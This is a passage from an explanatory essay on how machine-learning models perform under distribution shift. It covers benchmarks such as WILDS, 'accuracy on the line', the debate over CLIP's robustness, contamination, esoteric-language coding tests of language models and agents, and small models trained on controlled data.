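(The scores are percentages of right answers, except for the animals, where the measure is an average over species that also penalises false alarms.)

The wheat result comes from the most careful kind of comparison. The model trained on photographs of European fields and was tested on photographs of North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some places than in others, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse in North America even if it had trained there. To allow for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the North American photographs, then tested both models on the same North American photographs held back from training. The second model scored 13.7 points higher, and the difficulty of the test can't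 explain the difference because both models took the same one.

The last two rows isolate the effect of unfamiliarity less well. They compare an average with a low-scoring group, and some reviewers would fall below average even without any shift.

WILDS also includes only datasets on which models lost a lot of accuracy. It leaves out others the team examined, including one on recognising objects from a car in different places, because the shift did little harm. WILDS therefore shows how large real losses can be but is weak evidence of how common they are.

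One of the rejected datasets had a large performance gap that was not caused by unfamiliar inputs. It recorded police stops in New York, and the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Predictions were worse for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the data. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for some groups and places were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

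They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. CORAL makes the model's internal features more similar across groups in the training data, such as hospitals. IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every hospital, and Group DRO concentrates on whichever hospital has the highest loss. None clearly beat ordinary training on the tumour slides, where they scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average. Giving the neglected groups extra weight could help there because the training data included them.

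### A test for vision-language models

Building a shifted test is harder for models that learn from much of the web, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by using two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to select the test examples. They took photographs of everyday scenes and city streets from standard collections, in which people had already listed the objects. Each model then scored how well each object's name matched its photograph. A pair of photograph and object counted as out-of-distribution if the name scored very low, or if another object's name scored higher. Pairs that both models flagged went into a hard set, and pairs that only one flagged went into an easier set. The object in these pairs was usually in the background or had an unusual form.

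The researchers tested ten vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, typically about whether a picture contained a certain kind of object. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 92.0% correctly for ordinary pairs, 73.4% for the easier flagged set and 65.1% for the hard set. A version of Google's Gemini scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard set to 73.5%, but it made GPT-4o less accurate even on ordinary pairs, where its score fell to 78.1%.

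Some of this drop comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They selected pairs that two image models already handled poorly, but a bicycle half hidden at the edge of a street scene may be familiar and still hard to see. For open models, the team estimated how much the training data overlapped with pairs chosen the same way, and found very little overlap. They could not do this for GPT-4o or Gemini, and instead treated the drop in accuracy as the evidence that the pairs were out-of-distribution. That is circular if the aim is to learn whether unfamiliar pairs cause a drop. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the scores come from models well behind the best of late 2026.

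### Accuracy on the line

We need to compare many models to see whether progress on familiar data carries over to shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

For many shifts, plotting models' out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against their in-distribution (ID) accuracy gave points almost exactly on a line. Across 219 ImageNet classifiers, ID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Across 162 classifiers of satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on later years. In both cases, OOD accuracy was well below ID accuracy but predictable from it. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along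 the line and rarely off it.

The theory of the time gave researchers no reason to expect this. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far accuracy can fall, but within that limit it allows accuracy to vary in any way from model to model.

The line is straight only on a stretched scale, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. One such scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

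$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Miller and colleagues mostly used a close relative called the probit. Suppose that for some shift the line is

$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = 0.9\cdot\text{logit}(\text{ID}) - 1$$

A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. The line gives $0.9 \times 1.39 - 1 = 0.25$, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 56%. Doing the same for two better models gives:

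| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD errors for each ID error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 24 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 84% | 11 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.2 |

Raising in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts in-distribution errors fourfold, from 20 in every 100 answers to 5. Out-of-distribution errors fall about 2.7-fold, from 44 to 16. The better model still makes more errors out of distribution than in distribution.

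Whether better models lose less depends on how the loss is measured. As models improve, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio of OOD errors to ID errors grows. The same thing happened on ImageNetV2. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best classifier lost 10.7, but the shift multiplied AlexNet's errors by 1.3 and the best classifier's by 1.6. The ratio is more relevant when each mistake is serious.

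Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues had already seen one on ImageNetV2 and offered a simple model of how it could arise. Give every picture a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

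$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The probit scale undoes $\Phi$ and leaves the fraction inside the brackets, which is a straight-line function of skill. Since this holds for both test sets, the two accuracies are also straight-line functions of each other, with slope

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{ID}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{OOD}^2+1}}$$

Harder pictures push the whole line down, and a wider spread of difficulty makes it flatter. The classifier's design does not enter into it.

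Recht and colleagues did not present this as the true explanation. But it shows that the line holds only if all the classifiers roughly agree on which pictures are hard. Shortcuts can destroy that agreement. If one classifier relies on backgrounds and another on shapes, changing the background makes the same pictures hard for the first and easy for the second.

Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modelling two classes as clouds of points in $d$-dimensional space and letting the shift move the clouds in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that any given linear classifier uses, so the shift doesn't help or harm that classifier in particular. The accuracies then stay close to a line, with deviations that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the accuracies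 may no longer stay close to a line.

### Effective robustness

The line also gives researchers a way to separate a robust model from one that is merely accurate. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{ID}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to a set of ordinary models and converted back to percentages. On the example line, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about nine points. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy does better on both tests but has no effective robustness, because its OOD accuracy is what the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

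### Where the line breaks down

The tumour slides in WILDS are an exception. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The shift comes largely from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Making strong random changes to the training images reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

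Adding random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, a much simpler shift, also broke the pattern: ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas in this noise each pixel varies independently. When the team gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%, as their theory had predicted.

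ID and OOD accuracy can even move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the tumour slides to study ten networks that others had already trained. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a hundred times, varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers trained thousands more versions with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These covered a wider range of ID accuracy and made the trade-off obvious.

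Their explanation is that the models rely on shortcuts that, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs, help on familiar data and fail elsewhere. The more a model relies on them, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues used their own data to show how earlier studies had missed this. They plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes of training. The remaining models had similar ID scores and scattered OOD scores, and the downward slopes disappeared. They then found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In such cases, the common practice of choosing the model that scores best on familiar data means rejecting the models that do best after the shift.

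In their earlier work on mislabelled data, Sanyal and colleagues found one set of conditions that produces this reversal. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, after adding a false link between region and land use and corrupting labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. When the labels were correct, higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy despite the false link. The relationship was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

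The useful features don't predict a wrong label, so a network that memorises one must use irrelevant features, each with a small weight. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a weight of 0.01 and values that vary independently by about one unit. On familiar data their contributions mostly cancel, so together they typically change the network's score by about 0.3. A shift that pushes all of them one unit in the harmful direction changes the score by 10. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In their linear experiments, collecting more data with the same rate of wrong labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

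Some of these exceptions matter more in practice than others. One requires a false link, widespread mislabelling and complete memorisation all at once, and engineers can avoid the complete memorisation by stopping training early. The tumour slides are a greater concern because the classifiers were trained in the ordinary way and the shift was a move to another hospital.

### The dispute over CLIP

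For several years, no training method raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by much. Then in 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by checking which class name fits best. CLIP lost about six points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for standard ImageNet classifiers. It also did far better on sketches and artistic renderings of the ImageNet classes.

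CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, then trained one set of models on the pictures with that text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line, so learning from language did not by itself make a model more robust.

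Fang and colleagues then took the language out of training. They trained a network on only the pictures from 15 million captioned web photographs, then taught it classes by searching the captions for class names. Its accuracy was similar to that of CLIP-style training on the same photographs. Earlier work had shown that training on random subsets lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the amount of data was not the cause either. They concluded that a more varied training distribution accounted for almost all of CLIP's advantage, and that captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use web images that nobody had labelled by hand.

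But a varied collection of web images contains plenty of sketches, so it is unclear whether CLIP was robust to the shift or whether there was hardly any shift.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this measurement had been misleading. Effective robustness compares a model's OOD accuracy with what the line predicts from its ID accuracy, and earlier studies had used ImageNet as the ID test. But ImageNet is itself a shifted test for a model trained on web captions. Such a model scores lower on ImageNet than a classifier trained there, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model beats. When the researchers used web photographs as the ID test instead, the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust.

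Their remedy was to use both ID tests at once, replacing the line with a plane:

$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_2) + b$$

They fitted it to models trained on ImageNet, on the web collection LAION, and on mixtures of the two. ID accuracy explained 21.6% of the variation in accuracy on artistic renderings when ImageNet was the only ID test, and 98.2% when a LAION test was added. Using both tests also reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted tests from 6.0 points to zero. For publicly released CLIP-style models not used in the fit, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although they kept an advantage of 7.5 points on artistic renderings.

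Shi and colleagues cast doubt on whether CLIP-style training lets a model generalise further beyond its training data than ordinary training does. They did not show that CLIP is worse at recognising sketches than people had thought, and someone who needs to classify sketches should still prefer it. Their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it cannot settle the question for models whose training data are secret.

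Web data might cover the shifted tests by including near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found that about 3.1% of the sketches in a standard test had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate and 35% of those with no similar counterpart. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the copies helped, because images popular enough to be copied may also be easier to recognise.

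So the team removed images and retrained the model. Removing the tens of millions most like the test pictures reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. They then tried a narrower cut, removing every LAION image that was closer to a test picture than that picture's nearest match in ImageNet's training set. Measured by nearest match, the remaining web data were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet was. Accuracy fell only slightly on the corresponding tests.

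Near-copies of the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's success. The experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues does not rule out that broader coverage in the training data helped, because a collection without the closest matches can still contain many other sketches. A model can learn from those to recognise objects in line drawings, even if none of them closely resembles the test pictures.

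One way around the problem is to invent shifts that are unlikely to appear on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observed that an older test, ImageNet-C, uses blur, noise and similar defects that are common in web images, so they created six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines. Each distortion came in five strengths, and the task was to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes such as "bird" or "chair".

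Models' scores varied far more on the new test than on older ones. Among nine models trained on LAION images, the standard deviation was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common shifted tests. Web training therefore did not make every model robust to these distortions. But the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory. The people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and Li and colleagues chose some of the distortions because they are hard for human vision. Even so, the presence of similar pictures in the training data is a poor explanation for the best models' success on pictures this strange.

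CLIP can also easily lose its advantage through fine-tuning, which is further training on data for one particular task. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others showing that a pretrained model's effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning. The model becomes more accurate on that task's familiar data and moves back towards the line.

### From one shifted test to another

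Even a model that really is above the line for one shift may not be above it for others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this in language models on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, on one of two standard datasets. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on that dataset and seven others.

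Scores on the shifted tests would tend to rise together during training because the model was getting better at the task. To remove that effect, the researchers predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point in training and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the model's effective robustness at that point. They then checked whether a model that was doing better than predicted on one shifted test was also doing so on another.

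Doing better than the in-distribution (ID) score predicted on one shifted test did not generally mean doing better than predicted on another. For some pairs of tests, the differences between actual and predicted scores rose and fell together, and for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could show a positive relationship in one model and a negative one in another, and the relationships did not grow stronger with model size. These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, because the analysis had already removed whatever the ID score could predict. They are evidence against treating robustness as a general trait that one shifted test can measure.

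The evidence is limited to a single task and to models with at most 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on no more than 128 examples. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the pretraining data included the tests. Still, a single model's accuracy varied widely between tests. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on new examples from that dataset and 86.0% on a shifted test called MNLI. On PAWS, another shifted test, it scored 49.7%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

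## Do language models show the same pattern?

As with vision-language models, outsiders rarely know enough about a language model's training data to say which inputs are out-of-distribution. Companies keep secret both the training text of their leading models and the instructions and solved problems they use for further training. Even someone with the full text would struggle to prove that an input had zero probability, because almost any short string might appear somewhere on the web. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) say they started with a small model trained on text they could vouch for because of this difficulty.

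A prompt can also supply information that the training data lacked. A model whose training data didn't include a programming language can use a manual in its prompt when writing a program in that language. The X-ray classifier couldn't be given information about a new scanner in this way.

When researchers don't know a language model's training distribution, they instead count how often something appears in the training text of open models, rewrite familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms, or train small models from scratch on data they control.

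### How often something appears in the training text

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested open models on simple arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the training text. Although the method for multiplying is the same for every number, accuracy was in some cases more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth.

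Language models are similarly better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. In case well-known facts were simply easier, the team also retrained a model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

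The probability of the correct answer also affects accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of them when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which did much better overall but still made more mistakes when the correct answer was improbable.

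These results all concern the tail of the training distribution, where rare inputs barely affect the average loss. The arithmetic and cipher results are more informative than the results on obscure facts. Nobody can work out an obscure person's birthplace from general principles, so a model that has hardly seen the fact is bound to miss it. But multiplication and ciphers follow rules, and a model that had fully learned the rule would do equally well on rare numbers and unusual sentences.

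### When the test is in the training data

Sometimes the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. This happens easily because researchers publish their tests online, people discuss the answers, and companies then collect those web pages for training.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it has never seen. A test has 500 questions, and the model has memorised the answers to 100 of them from its training text. It gets those 100 right plus 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. The score doesn't distinguish recalled answers from solved ones, so the model looks better at new problems than it is. If the test was meant to measure performance on unfamiliar inputs, the ID–OOD gap also looks smaller than it is. Searching the training text for the questions' exact wording would catch some copies but miss translations and paraphrases.

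Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, cite two attempts to measure contamination. In one, Zhang and others compared models' scores on GSM8k, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a similar set free of contamination. Some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8k. In the other, Gupta and others changed the order of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and accuracy fell by up to 13%. This result is weaker evidence of contamination, because reordering would hurt a model that had memorised the letter of the right answer, but also one with a general bias towards certain positions.

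One remedy is to write new questions after a model's training has ended. Another is to keep the questions private.

### Rewriting familiar tasks

Researchers can also change a task so that a memorised answer no longer works. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eleven tasks with altered rules. One was addition in base nine, where 58 + 14 makes 73 instead of 72. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually scored above chance on the altered tasks but well below their scores on the ordinary versions. They did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven.

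This suggests that the models' skill depended partly on familiar conditions. But people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, at least at first. An altered task can be harder as well as less familiar, which also complicates a much more dramatic result from 2026.

Sharma and Chopra wanted problems that models could certainly solve, in a form the models had rarely seen. They wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. They then asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer reads in several directions, and a Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.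 In principle, all five can compute anything Python can.

A program counted as correct only if it gave exactly the right output on all six test inputs. The two strongest models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. According to the May 2026 revision of the study, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages. The problems they solved there were all among the 20 easiest.

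The researchers tried five ways of prompting:

- In the zero-shot condition, the model received the language's documentation and the problem, and had one attempt.
- The few-shot condition added three solved examples.
- In self-scaffolding, the model saw what its program had done on the tests and could revise it up to five times.
- A variant of self-scaffolding added a second model, which read the failed program and gave advice in words.
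- In the last condition, one model planned the algorithm, another translated the plan into code, and a third diagnosed the failures.

Solved examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, came from GPT-5.4 with self-scaffolding. Neither the adviser nor the planner did better, though both required more model calls. More attempts didn't help much either. GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once when given eight independent tries at each, compared with 5.0% when given a single try.

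Models failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote a valid program that did the wrong thing, for example by moving one memory cell too far. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs were invalid and never ran.

### The same problems with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra followed up in June 2026 with *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They dropped Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. For each problem, an agent could test its work as often as it liked and submit up to three answers. After each submission, it learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed.

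GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In an earlier result on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's Codex agent scored 13.8% in Brainfuck even with an interpreter, so access to tools doesn't guarantee success.

The strongest agents succeeded largely by avoiding writing in the unfamiliar languages directly. Brainfuck has no variables and no command for reading a number. To add 5 and 7, a program has to read each digit as a character code, convert it, add the values, split the result into a 1 and a 2, and print each one. The programmer has to keep track of what each memory cell holds. Opus first tried to write this program by hand, but its 1,884-character attempt failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the cells by name and generated the Brainfuck code, which was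 24,500 characters long and passed every test. Opus reused parts of the generator on later problems.

Sharma and colleagues then banned generators and made the agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus went from solving 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. With generators in JavaScript instead of Python, Opus solved 63 and GPT-5.4 solved 77, so Python was not essential.

Written advice on building a generator did not help weaker agents much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and 12 with the advice. When the researchers gave it working helper code, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from four to seven with the same code.

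These results also show that a score near 100% can be a poor guide to performance after a shift. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 98.8% of the problems in Python without tools, almost as many as GPT-5.4, so the Python test was too easy to separate the two models. In the esoteric languages with tools, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

The later scores could come from contamination, which becomes more likely with each new model because the problems and their tests are public. It is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, the same month the benchmark first appeared. Sharma and Chopra plan to add private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. General exposure to the languages is harder to rule out. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the closed models' training data, so they do not claim that the languages are strictly outside the training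 distribution.

### Unfamiliar, or just awkward?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to rarity in the training data. To measure rarity, they counted the projects labeled with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub. Python had 684,596. The table compares those counts with GPT-5.4's scores.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score from prompting, May 2026 | Score as an agent with tools, June 2026 |
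|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

All five languages are far rarer than Python, but among the five, the rarer ones do not consistently get lower scores from prompting. Befunge-98 has the highest score despite having fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace, and Shakespeare, which has the fewest projects, scores higher than Whitespace. The design of the languages explains some of these differences at least as well as rarity does. Befunge-98 has built-in commands for reading and printing whole numbers, which Brainfuck lacks. Five languages are too few to separate the effects of rarity and design, and project labels are only a rough guide to how much text in each language a model was trained on.

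Whitespace is the clearest case of a language that is awkward to write. Models kept adding visible characters, such as an introductory sentence in English, even when instructed not to. Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejected such programs at the first visible character, though under the language's rules it should ignore them. The score of zero may therefore partly reflect how the test was run. With tools, GPT-5.4 and both larger Claude models solved every Whitespace problem. An agent can write a short program that turns readable instructions into spaces and tabs, so it doesn't have to produce the invisible text itself.

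Sharma and Chopra defend their explanation by pointing out that AI systems could already solve olympiad mathematics and had contributed to new mathematical results, so the problems were not too hard in themselves. Models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. This evidence rules out difficult algorithms as the cause, as the perfect scores in Python already had. The awkwardness of the languages could still be the cause, because Rust is meant for practical work, whereas Urban Müller created Brainfuck to make its compiler, the program that translates the code for the computer, as small as possible.

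There is also no human comparison. One of the researchers solved most of the problems from the same documentation, using an interpreter to check the work. This shows that the tasks were possible, but not how many an ordinary programmer would solve in one attempt.

Unfamiliarity probably still played a part. A generator helps because it moves most of the work into a language the model knows well, and models that had seen as much Brainfuck as Python might not need one. But the 0–11% range measures how well models could write these languages directly with little chance to test their work. It is not a limit on the problems they could solve in them. For Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's count rose from 5 problems out of 80 with prompting to 29 as an agent without generators, then to 79 with them. (The agents' instructions also included some standard coding patterns, so tools may not explain all of the first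 rise.)

Sharma and Chopra accept that they haven't shown what caused the gap. They suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training, while keeping its complexity the same.

### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch can make sure an input is new to it. Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so misspelled words were out-of-distribution for this model. The researchers then added one typo to each of a growing share of the words in new stories.

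The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine the effect inside the model. This is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text. As in the experiment with brightened photographs, there was no sharp boundary where the text became unfamiliar.

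This experiment counted features and did not measure mistakes. Misspelled text is also less regular than clean text, so even a model that handled it well might need more features to represent it.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy instead. They studied chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, in an artificial setting called DataAlchemy. Each problem gives the model a short string of letters and two operations to apply in order. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model has to write the string after the first operation, then the final answer.

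On combinations of operations that it had seen in training, the model was right every time. The results on new combinations are below.

| Combinations in training | New combination | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
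| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, shifting ABCD twice gives BCDA and then CDAB. The model wrote BCDA correctly, but in training a shift at the start was always followed by a rotation. If the model kept to that pattern, it would wrongly turn BCDA into OPQN.

In the last two rows, the model got the right answer even though its written steps did not follow the instructions. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so a model that always rotates first still gets the right answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it was correct.

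Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the strings and the number of operations in each problem. A model trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Training on more one-operation examples improved accuracy on one-operation problems but reduced it on two-operation problems, and a model trained on only one kind could not solve the other.

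To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Insertions lowered performance the most. Changing the letters or the names of the operations lowered it much more than changing the surrounding words, which is unsurprising because the letters and operation names define the problem.

Further training quickly fixed the failures, though only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples used a new combination. This fits the view that the model learns whatever patterns its data contain, but it also means that a small gap in the data can have a large effect.

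Some of the failures are weak evidence about reasoning. In one test, the model had seen only rotate–rotate and then had to shift. Nothing in its training showed what "shift" meant, so no method of learning could have succeeded. The first two rows of the table are fairer tests because training included both operations, but the model had still seen only three combinations. It could fit these equally well by memorising three procedures or by learning to apply each operation in turn, much as position and shape both separated the stars from the moons.

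Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the expected loss after a shift:

$$R_{test} \le \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{train}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to any one set of inputs. If the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is more than $2B$. The loss can't exceed $B$, so in these tests the bound rules out no possible loss, as can happen with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

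### Do small models speak for large ones?

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to drawing conclusions about large reasoning models from these letter puzzles. The model in the first version of the study, from August 2025, had only about 600,000 parameters, and Goedecke argues that reasoning appears only in much larger models. The puzzles also have a single fixed procedure, so they do not require a model to abandon a failed approach and try another, as reasoning models do on hard problems. Goedecke adds that people also reason worse outside their own field, and the study did not compare the model with people.

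In a later version of the study, Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about model size. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found similar failures. They also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles, and accuracy again fell as the test problems became less like the training examples.

The fine-tuned models' failures may come partly from the fine-tuning itself. CLIP lost much of its robustness when researchers fine-tuned it on a narrow task, and a language model fine-tuned on a few letter operations may lose robustness in the same way. If so, its failures are weaker evidence about what the original model could do with a new problem described in its prompt.

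The coding agents provide evidence from larger models without that extra training. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 read a short description of Whitespace and solved all 80 problems in it. This was a much bigger change of format than adding a symbol to a letter puzzle. The comparison is not exact, because the agents could run their programs and correct their mistakes, while the letter-puzzle models had to answer without feedback.

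## Can the newest models solve unfamiliar problems?

A model that can act and see the results can gather information that its training data lacked. The coding agents did this each time they ran a Brainfuck program and looked at the output. As in the sine example, one measurement from outside the training data can be as informative as many from inside it, and an agent can take such measurements by exploring. The model can use each result without changing its parameters, because the result is added to the text it reads before its next action.

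ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability directly with 135 small computer games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing.

### The ARC-AGI series

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series in 2019 with ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2.

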